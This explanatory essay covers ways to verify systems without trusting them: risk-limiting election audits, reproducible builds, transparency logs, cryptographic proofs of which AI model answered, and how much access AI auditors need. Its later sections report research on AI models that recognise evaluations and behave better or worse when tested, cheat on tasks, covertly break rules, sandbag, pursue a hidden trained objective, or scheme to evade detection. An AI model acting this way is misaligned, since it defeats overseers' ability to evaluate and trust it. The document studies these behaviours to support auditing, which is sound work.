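One software-dependent part can spoil an otherwise good design. Suppose a polling station scans paper ballots but signs voters in on a tablet that keeps no paper record. Officials can recount the ballots, but they have to rely on the tablet's software for the number of voters, so they can't independently check whether someone added ballots to the box.

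A system doesn't need published source code to be software-independent, since a hand count works equally well if the scanner's code is secret. Publishing the code isn't enough either, because reviewers can't realistically find every error in a large program and usually can't tell whether the code they reviewed is the code that ran. The developer of GNU.FREE, an early open-source voting program, gave up on it after three years partly for this reason. The developer points out in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that in the 2003 primaries 17 California counties used uncertified software from one manufacturer, and 41 counties in Indiana used uncertified software from another. An Australian project published its code and included a paper trail as a check for voters, but the government removed the paper trail to save money on printers.

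Officials can test a voting machine on election day by setting it aside and casting practice votes on it, but malicious code might work correctly whenever it detects a test. Rivest concludes that people should verify the election's results rather than the voting system.

### Confirming a winner from a few hundred ballots

Counting every ballot by hand is slow, and most reported winners did win. A risk-limiting audit lets officials stop early when a random sample of ballots supports the reported winner strongly enough. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, meaning one where a full hand count would show a different winner. A 10 per cent risk limit means that if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 90 per cent chance of leading to a full hand count, not that the reported winner has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

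The simplest widely used method is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*, designed for audits that look only at the paper. Suppose two candidates are running and the machines report that the winner got a share *s* of the vote. Officials keep a running score, *T*:

1. Start with *T* = 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random from all the ballots cast, and read it by eye.
3. If it is for the reported winner, multiply *T* by 2*s*. If it is for the loser, multiply *T* by 2(1 − *s*).
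4. If *T* has reached 1 divided by the risk limit, stop and confirm the winner. Otherwise draw again, or give up and count everything by hand.

If the reported share is 55 per cent, each ballot for the winner multiplies *T* by 1.1 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. At a 10 per cent risk limit the target is 10. Suppose officials have drawn 470 ballots. If 259 of them are for the winner, *T* is about 11.6 and the audit can stop. If only 258 are, *T* is about 9.5 and they have to keep drawing ballots. If 250 are, *T* is only about 1.9, although the winner is still ahead in the sample.

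*T* measures how much better the sample fits the reported result than it fits a tie. If the election was a tie, each ballot drawn is equally likely to multiply *T* by 2*s* or by 2(1 − *s*), which average 1. *T* then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching £10 is at most one in ten. If it were higher, they could stop at £10 and come out ahead on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. If the reported winner actually lost, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller still. The guarantee therefore holds no matter how often officials look at the score or what caused the error.

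The expected sample depends heavily on the margin. If the reported share is correct, the audit needs about 470 ballots on average when *s* is 55 per cent and about 11,600 when it is 51 per cent. In a typical hundred ballots, a candidate with 55 per cent has ten more than the loser, and each ballot changes *T* by 10 per cent. A candidate with 51 per cent has only two more, and each ballot changes *T* by only 2 per cent. The lead is a fifth as large and each ballot counts for a fifth as much, so the audit needs about 25 times as many ballots. If *m* is the winner's lead as a fraction of the vote and α is the risk limit, the expected sample is approximately

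2 ln(1/α) / *m*²

Neither this formula nor the rule for *T* includes the total number of ballots. A random ballot is as informative in a state with five million voters as in a county with 100,000, so 470 ballots are about enough for either. Turnout matters only in small elections. For example, a town with 8,000 voters and a 51 per cent winner should count every ballot.

These figures are averages, and about one audit in ten needs more than twice the expected number of ballots. BRAVO can also lead to a full count when the reported winner is correct but the machines overstated the lead. If the machines report 55 per cent and the true share is 52, *T* tends to fall, because the sample fits a tie slightly better than it fits the report. In *ALPHA*, Stark (2022) presents a method that adjusts to the ballots officials have already read, and notes that BRAVO also can't handle some sampling methods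 that are more efficient or legally required.

Another improvement is to compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. This requires machines that keep such records and a way to match them to the paper ballots, but the sample then grows roughly in proportion to 1/*m* instead of 1/*m*². The choice of method can greatly change how many ballots must be checked. Officials tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards in Georgia's 2022 audit, but Stark (2023) calculates that a newer method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300.

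### Georgia in 2020

Georgia's 2020 presidential election was almost the worst case for this kind of audit. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about a quarter of a percentage point, with roughly five million votes cast. With a 10 per cent risk limit, BRAVO would have needed about 700,000 ballots on average, with a one in ten chance of needing more than about 1.4 million. Officials would have had to find each of those ballots in boxes spread across 159 counties. They instead counted every ballot by hand, which confirmed that Biden had won.

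A 2021 column in Communications of the ACM reports that Georgia could count by hand only because its audit law allowed a full count if the race was close enough. State law otherwise prohibited hand counts. The authors think this was lucky, and would prefer every state to count paper in public on election night, as Britain and Canada do. They also point out that few officials could work out for themselves when a risk-limiting audit may stop.

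That last objection matters if one accepts the German court's view that citizens should be able to check an election without expert knowledge. Anyone with a calculator can follow the multiplications, but most people would have to take the proof of the 10 per cent guarantee on trust. A full hand count needs no such trust, but it takes far more work, especially since an American ballot may include dozens of races.

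The column also claims that risk-limiting audits are worse at finding errors scattered thinly across a state than errors concentrated in one place. This is a fair criticism of older audits that recount a fixed 1 per cent of ballots, but it is wrong about BRAVO. Because officials draw from all the ballots, *T* depends only on how many of them are for each candidate, not on where the errors occurred. If scattered errors changed the winner, the audit has the same 90 per cent chance of leading to a full count.

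But good evidence doesn't guarantee trust. The column cites polling in which only two in three American voters were confident that the 2020 election had been free and fair.

### When the paper is wrong

A risk-limiting audit can only confirm what the paper shows. If someone swaps ballots beforehand, the audit will confirm the altered result. *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), a guide from the international election-support organisation IFES, therefore lists a trustworthy paper trail among the prerequisites, along with a ballot manifest, which records how many ballots each box or batch holds. Officials use the manifest to draw ballots at random, so ballots in a box missing from it can never be drawn. Officials shouldn't take these numbers from the voting machines, because the audit would then rely on the software it is meant to check. Verified Voting (2020), a non-profit that promotes paper ballots,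 found after a 2018 audit in Orange County, California, that compiling a manifest independently can be difficult.

The paper can also be wrong from the start if a machine printed it. Suppose 100,000 people vote on machines that print their ballots, and candidate A really wins by 3,000 votes. The machines print 2,000 of A's votes as votes for B. If 7 per cent of the affected voters notice, as in the experiment that Appel and Stark cite, 140 people correct their ballots and 1,860 wrong ones remain. B now wins by 720 votes. An audit would probably confirm B's win, and so would a full hand count. Officials would have received 140 complaints, but each would look like a case of a voter pressing the wrong button.

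Rivest counts such machines as software-independent, assuming that enough voters check what the machine prints, and suggests more voter education if they don't. The definition requires only that voters can detect and report a machine's mistake, not that they can prove it. This is a weakness, because 140 people who are sure of what they pressed can't show anyone else that they are right. The simplest solution is to reserve the machines for people who need them and have everyone else mark the paper by hand.

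### Rebuilding a program from its source

Most software produces no record that outsiders can recount as they can paper ballots. People who want to check a messaging app or a hospital's scheduling system often have to start by finding out which program is running. Developers write source code, which people can read, and a tool called a compiler turns it into the program that a computer runs. Someone who has read the source code can't easily tell whether a given program came from it.

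Reproducible builds let outsiders check whether a program matches its published source code. The developer publishes the source code, the exact versions of the tools, and a hash of the finished program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Other people then compile the source code on their own computers and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the program is what those tools produce from that source. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation or the order in which the computer reads the files. Tor Browser and many of the programs in Debian, a version of Linux, are built this way.

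A rebuild catches tampering that happens between the source code and the customer. In an attack discovered in December 2020, intruders got into the build system of the software company SolarWinds and inserted malicious code while the company compiled an update. About 18,000 customers installed the update. Compiling the company's own copy of the source code on a clean computer would have produced a different program from the one they received. An auditor could have done this in confidence, without SolarWinds publishing its code. The GAO did something similar in Sarasota when it watched the manufacturer recompile the voting software.

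A matching hash doesn't show that the source code is safe. In 2024 a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux, hid a backdoor in the files of a new release. Anyone who rebuilt the tool from those files would have reproduced the flaw. An engineer happened to find it while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower. If every builder uses the same corrupted compiler, their programs will also match even though all of them are corrupted, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in a 1984 lecture. A rebuild also doesn't show which program is running on somebody else's server.

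Reproducible builds are also of limited use for AI models. Outsiders can rebuild the program that runs a model, but the model's parameters come from training, and repeating a frontier model's training costs far more than an outsider can afford.

### Public logs of what is running

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It wanted to show that its servers would not keep or expose users' data, so it needed a way for outsiders to know what those servers were running. The design relies on a public append-only log, a list that anyone can read and that the operator can add to but can't otherwise change without leaving evidence.

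The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, represents the whole list. Changing any old entry would change the root. Confirming that an entry is in a list of a million takes only about 20 hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes. A similar short proof shows that today's list contains yesterday's list unchanged. The operator could still show different lists to different people, so observers need to compare the roots they have received.

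Apple's system uses its log as follows:

1. Apple records a hash of each version of its server software in the log.
2. A server sends the phone a statement of which software it is running, signed with a key held in the server's hardware.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers whose software appears in the log can read it.
4. Apple publishes the software itself, so that researchers can examine it.

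If the hardware works as designed, the phone has good evidence that the software reading its request is in the public log. Neither Apple nor a government pressuring it could then run a special version for one person without putting it in the log, where everyone could see it. If observers compare the log's roots, this comes close to the common knowledge that Buterin wants.

The log doesn't show that anyone has inspected the software or that it is free of flaws. Apple promised in 2024 to publish each version within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaced it, so a bad version could in principle run for weeks before researchers could look at it. The log would help them work out afterwards what happened, but it wouldn't protect people who used the service in the meantime.

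The phone also depends on the hardware key. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that checks of this kind shift trust to the chip's manufacturer, its built-in software and its resistance to key extraction. Apple designs both the chips and the service, so the log offers less protection against deliberate cheating by Apple than against a rogue employee or an outside attacker. Still, secretly corrupting chips is harder than changing the software on a server, and the method adds little enough overhead for Apple to use it on ordinary requests.

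### Proving which AI model answered

A customer who pays for an expensive AI model usually can't tell whether the provider ran it or substituted a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof could let the customer check this without trusted hardware. It proves mathematically that a computation followed certain rules while keeping chosen details secret, such as the model's parameters.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. After answering a request, it produces a proof that the model with those parameters gives that answer to that request. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer.

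The customer can check the model's work much faster than by repeating it. Running a language model mostly means multiplying tables of numbers, so the provider has to prove many claims of the form "these terms add up to *v*". A method called sumcheck checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds. In the first round, the provider sends a simple polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are supposed to be the totals of the two halves of the sum. The customer checks that these add up to *v*, picks a random number and asks the provider to justify the polynomial's value at that number. That value is itself a sum with half as many terms. After *n* rounds, the customer has only one value left to check, using the commitment.

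A provider that lied about *v* has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so they will almost certainly differ at the customer's random number, and the provider then has to defend another false claim. If there are |F| possible random numbers, the lie goes undetected through all the rounds with probability at most *nd*/|F|. For a million terms, *n* is about 20, so with polynomials of degree 2 and about 2¹²⁴ possible numbers, the probability is less than one in 10³⁵. In practice, the random numbers come from a hash of everything sent so far, so the provider can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

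Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that an earlier system took nearly 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). Producing a proof is slow because the provider has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation, and because proofs use very different arithmetic from the kind AI chips do quickly.

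Proving which model produced an output has become much faster. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, found that none of the four vendors it surveyed offered such proofs, and judged that they needed more research. On 2 November Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a common data-centre chip. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA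 escribió* (2026). But FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text normally.

Sable, another system released that month, has somewhat lower overhead relative to the model it checks. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on a single chip, for about 6.4 cents. This is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices between words. The customer contributes to the random seed, so the provider cannot rerun the model until it gets a reply it prefers.

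Sable achieves this partly by giving up secrecy. Each proof reveals a little about the parameters, and someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model. Sable is therefore suitable for models whose parameters are already public. FlashProve hides the parameters, but by default it checks only one token per proof, and it can't detect when a provider has cut a reply short.

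### The model in the proof and the model in use

Both systems' proofs apply to a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. Ordinary AI chips round numbers during a calculation, so the result can depend on the order in which the chips add the numbers. A proof needs a calculation that gives exactly the same answer every time, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

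The whole-number version is close to the original but not identical. Solberg found that Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. For two other models, the whole-number versions scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. If a provider offered customers the whole-number version, the proof would cover exactly what they received, but the provider would have to accept the small loss of accuracy and change how it runs the model.

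If the provider keeps running the ordinary version, an honest reply may fail the check. In a test described in FlashProve's documentation, none of the 192 stored replies produced with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. The check can allow for small differences, but this also gives a dishonest provider some room to make changes.

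Song, an independent researcher, has tried to prove claims about the ordinary version directly. The provider records its calculation as it runs, commits to the record, and then proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within normal rounding. If half of the work is bad, the probability that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this small because a provider could secretly make a vast number of attempts and publish only one that passes.

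By default, though, the guarantee applies only if at least half the work is bad. A provider could skip just under half the calculation, or replace just under half the tokens, on every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as many samples, and the work of checking increases almost in proportion. The default is good enough to catch a provider that answers a whole request with a cheaper model, which is probably the most common way to cheat, but not someone who changes a few important words, such as a drug dose.

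### Using proofs sparingly

A provider can commit to its model and record every request and reply, and an auditor can later demand proofs for a random sample. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of requests, an auditor who picked 60 requests would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that the cheaper model handled. Even with FlashProve's overhead, proving one request in a thousand would add less than a tenth to the chip time spent processing requests. This works only if the provider can't edit the record after learning which requests the auditor has picked, and a public log of hashes could prevent such edits.

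An auditor who is allowed to run the model can do the same check without a cryptographic proof by rerunning the chosen requests and comparing the answers. This takes about as much computation as the original run, instead of 40 to 95 times as much. The auditor still has to allow for rounding, and the public has to trust the auditor. Proofs are therefore most useful where a company won't let any outsider use its parameters, or where the people who need convincing don't trust any auditor the company would accept, as might happen between two rival governments.

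### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only that the output came from the parameters the provider committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that those parameters may be less capable than the provider advertises. If the parameters are public, anyone can compute their fingerprint and compare it with the provider's. If they are secret, someone who has seen them needs to confirm what the fingerprint stands for.

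A proof that a result came from a particular model does not show that the model is safe or fair. If the company behind COMPAS had attached a proof to Eric Loomis's risk score, the court would have known that the score came from the same formula as everyone else's, but not whether the formula worked on people in Wisconsin or rated minority defendants too harshly. Houston's teachers would have gained a little more from a proof, since they had no way to tell whether the district's contractor had followed its own method. But a proof does not check that the input data is correct. If the district had linked a teacher to the wrong students, the teacher's score would have been wrong even though the calculation was done correctly.

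Proofs could help with safety in a more limited way, by showing that the AI model people use is the one that was tested. An outside evaluator who tests a model before its release currently cannot confirm that the company is still serving it a month later. If the company made a cryptographic commitment to the model before the test, and later proved that a random selection of replies came from it, the evaluator could tell whether the company had switched models. Customers would then know that the findings applied to the model they were using, but they would still have to ask how good the test was.

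## How much an auditor needs to see

An outsider who tests an AI model can examine only what the company opens to them. Any customer has black-box access, but a company can let an auditor see much more:

| What the auditor gets | What it can help them find out |
| --- | --- |
| Replies to their own requests | How often the model errs, and whether it treats groups differently |
| The probabilities behind a reply | How close the model came to replying differently |
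| The model's unedited written reasoning | Why it acted as it did, so far as it wrote this down |
| Activations | Whether it may be deceiving someone, or has recognised a test, without writing so |
| Permission to retrain the model | Whether safety training has hidden a dangerous ability without removing it |
| A version with weaker safeguards | What someone could do with the model after getting past its safeguards |
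| Training data and earlier versions | Where a bad habit came from, and whether it has gone or is only harder to see |
| Documents and interviews with staff | Whether the company follows its own safety rules |

How long an auditor has with a model also matters. Some outside evaluators get less than a week before release, or no time at all, while others get more than 20 working days. A longer period lets them design new tests and repeat any that go wrong.

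Plenty of one kind of access doesn't make up for lacking another. An auditor could study a model's activations for a year without learning that staff had skipped a safety review, which a single interview might reveal. But interviewing staff is a poor way to find out whether the model lies.

### Four levels of assurance

Anyone who reads an audit report needs to know how far the auditor relied on the company's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The level describes the audit rather than the AI, so a dangerous model could receive an audit at the highest level.

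- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They can mostly draw conclusions about one particular system, such as whether its safeguards held up under the tests they ran.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. They can say something about how it manages risk, including the risk from models that only its own staff use.
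- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and can be more confident in the same kinds of conclusion, but can't exclude the possibility that the company has deceived them.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best that auditors were achieving in January 2026. They recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

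This complicates Amodei's pacing plan. A company that broke the agreement would try to hide it, and only an AAL-4 audit could rule out such deception. The plan could work even if inspectors missed some violations, but at AAL-2 it would be hard to tell how many they were missing.

Audit findings also go out of date. A company may change a model, or the software around it, within days of the auditor's visit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

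### Swapping access for questions

The assurance levels don't show how much an auditor gains from each kind of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by using small neural networks, called probes, as artificial auditors. Each probe received the evidence a real auditor would see and learned to answer the audit's question from it.

They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries, and the amount of computing power, which they represented by the probe's size. The probe could see only the model's output, or also the probabilities or raw scores behind it, or also the activations of one or more hidden layers (the stages of calculation between a neural network's input and output). They ran each combination 64 times and looked for different combinations that worked equally well. If an auditor with little access and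 many queries does as well as one with a lot of access and few queries, access and queries are interchangeable for that task.

The first task was to measure unfairness. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, on artificial data. They rewarded some classifiers for treating two groups differently and penalised others for it, so that the gap between the groups varied widely. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the answers and estimated the gap in the model's average prediction. Extra queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, at least for the larger probes. Making the probe bigger reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, and access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 1 to 3.

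Suppose a lender's model approves half the applicants in each of two groups. An auditor who checks 50 people from each group will typically misjudge the gap in approval rates by about 10 percentage points, just by chance. With 5,000 people from each, the typical error falls to about one point. The auditor needs only the model's outputs to measure the gap, so the main problem is getting enough of them. ProPublica needed thousands of COMPAS scores, but not the formula behind them, to find a racial disparity.

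The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. The auditor asks a model about one case, and the developer secretly returns the model's response to a similar case that gets the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 classifiers for this task. They scored each probe by the chance that it would give a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false response than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

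Probes that saw only the model's yes or no scored about 0.5, even with 1,400 queries per model. Seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the one nearest the input another 0.05, and the layer between them almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only if the probe could see more than the answer. The early layers probably still carry details of the case that are lost in a yes or no. A developer would also find it harder to fake several layers of activations than to change one word.

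In the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from an existing collection of transcripts in which a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. For probes without any hidden layer, going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 added about 0.17, bringing the average score to 0.90. That was slightly below the 0.92 that probes reached with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts. Probes with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98. For Mistral's model, however, more data could make up for the missing layers.

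More data can therefore replace access in a fairness audit, but not when the auditor suspects that the answers are fake. In audits for lies, more data replaced most of the access but usually not all of it. A regulator who demanded the same access for every audit would ask for too much for some and too little for others.

With full access and the most data, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes for two of the language models did no better than guessing. Extra transcripts often made this worse, perhaps because the probes were detecting an instruction to deceive rather than deception in general. This is a serious weakness, since an auditor usually won't know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

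The results for the first two tasks come from tiny models with five inputs each, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a frontier model. Auditors with better methods might also learn more from the same evidence.

### The hidden objective

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may benefit more from deep access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. The model had learned to behave in ways it predicted would score well with the automated systems that grade AI models during training, even when this didn't help the user. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its replies, did not.

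Goyal and colleagues cite this game as direct evidence about access. It is suggestive, but only one team had limited access, and another team with the same access might have succeeded. The successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so we can't tell from their success which mattered more. Someone who searches the training data for the right words can find an objective very quickly. An auditor of a real model would have far more data to search and wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

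### Cars that passed only in the laboratory

An auditor doesn't always need deep access to expose a hidden behaviour, even a deliberate one. American regulators used to test a car's emissions mainly by running it on laboratory rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software for its diesel cars that detected this test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

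The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. In 2013 they put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them around California and beyond. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the limit in laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it on the road.

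Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. California's regulator then tested repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much. After regulators threatened not to approve the next year's models, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The West Virginia researchers had only black-box access and didn't need to see the software. They succeeded because they measured the cars in conditions that the software didn't treat as a test. They also didn't need Volkswagen's permission, since anyone can get a car and drive it. But Volkswagen didn't confess until about 16 months after the results were published, and the regulators' power to block new models probably ended the delay.

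### Models that recognise a test

AI models can also recognise tests without being programmed to. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, attributes this evaluation awareness to models' general skill at working out what situation they are in. That skill is useful for ordinary work, so it tends to improve as models do.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. But a model that considers this possibility may still conclude that the situation is real, and one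 that concludes it is in a test may behave no differently.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An automated process examines the model's internal activity and scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model then behaved better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the other safety results.

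Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found that two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

Auditors can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, wrote about possibly being in a test only 0.8 per cent of the time, but its activations suggested that it had recognised one 6.5 per cent of the time. Apollo Research uses this finding to argue that outside evaluators need to see activations as well as written reasoning. The true rate could be higher still. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

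### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

AI models sometimes break rules less often when their reasoning mentions being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less during emissions tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model partway through a task. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate at which the model secretly broke the rules rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An auditor with ordinary access couldn't have run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning.

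Claude Fable 5.2 reacted more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated 34 per cent of the time. When peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The results come from a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

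OpenAI found the opposite when it compared tests with real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded to a warning or restriction during a long task. They took the real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

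This is probably because many of the models guessed wrongly what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8 per cent when they thought they had to resist malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick and ignored it. When Hsu and Arnesen checked this by experiment, telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its results strongly in opposite directions.

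This may also explain Fable 5.2's sudden honesty, since peralice disclosed in the added line what the benchmark was measuring as well as that it was a benchmark. Hsu and Arnesen warn that their real and test cases matched only roughly, and six models from one company are a small sample.

In these experiments, the effect of being tested differs in size and even direction, so an auditor cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment, such as doubling the measured rate of bad behaviour. For the same reason, a high rate of evaluation awareness makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety, and sometimes makes a bad one weaker evidence of danger, but it is not itself evidence that a model is dangerous.

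Another problem is that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's risk report discusses this possibility, known as sandbagging. A model might underperform because a person told it to, or to improve its chances of release. An auditor who sees only a low score can't easily tell whether the model was unable to help with a cyberattack or chose not to.

### Looking for the equivalent of a road test

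One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from records of real work inside the company. But OpenAI has found that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next. Infobae reports that even simulations based on real conversations can fail if a simulated tool returns inconsistent results.

Another approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research argues that if a company's own staff use a method like this, outside evaluators should get an equivalent. This seems a reasonable default, since outsiders would otherwise have to rely on a weaker test that the company has already judged inadequate. But access to the internals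 has limits, because cryptographers have proved that someone can hide behaviour in certain kinds of model so well that no efficient inspection will find it.

The closest thing to a road test is to examine what a model does in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases, compared with 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases. The West Virginia researchers could drive a car on the road themselves, but an outside auditor can't repeat Hsu and Arnesen's method alone, because only OpenAI has the records of what millions of people ask its models to do. Those records would probably be more useful to an auditor than another set of artificial tests, but they are also among the hardest things for a company to share.

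### What companies could lose

Companies worry first about theft. The greatest danger is that someone steals a model's parameters, but ordinary access also carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used such access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train a cheaper model on its replies.

Companies also have trade secrets and customers' privacy to protect. An auditor who reads records of real use may see medical questions, unpublished work or a client's source code. Removing names helps, but a detailed conversation can still reveal who wrote it.

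Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them in advance can train its model on them and make the test useless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore argues that any arrangement has to protect both sides.

Companies can add that outsiders won't understand a system as well as the people who built it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. This is right, but it is a reason to let auditors talk to the company's staff, and it hardly justifies showing them less.

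The strength of the case for secrecy depends on what kind of information the auditor would need. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as an idea for a better training method. A company can protect bulk data by making auditors work on its own computers and limiting how much they can copy. Auditors can remember an idea, however, so the company has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it. Other industries accept this risk. Financial auditors regularly learn things that could move a company's share price, and chip factories handle the designs of competing clients.

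The experiments by Goyal and colleagues give companies a better argument for limiting access than a general appeal to secrecy. A company facing a fairness audit can reasonably offer many more queries instead of access to its model's internals. For detecting lies, it might offer one hidden layer, since the other layers added so little. But a company can't expect outputs alone to prove that they are genuine. For that, it would have to open the internals or use something like the cryptographic proofs that FlashProve and Sable produce.

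### Looking before the model is finished

Most outside tests happen shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research argues that this may be too late to detect scheming, by which it means an AI secretly pursuing goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities. A scheming model would escape detection if it misbehaved only when nobody could catch it and nobody could follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version of the same model might be worse at hiding its scheming and therefore easier to catch.

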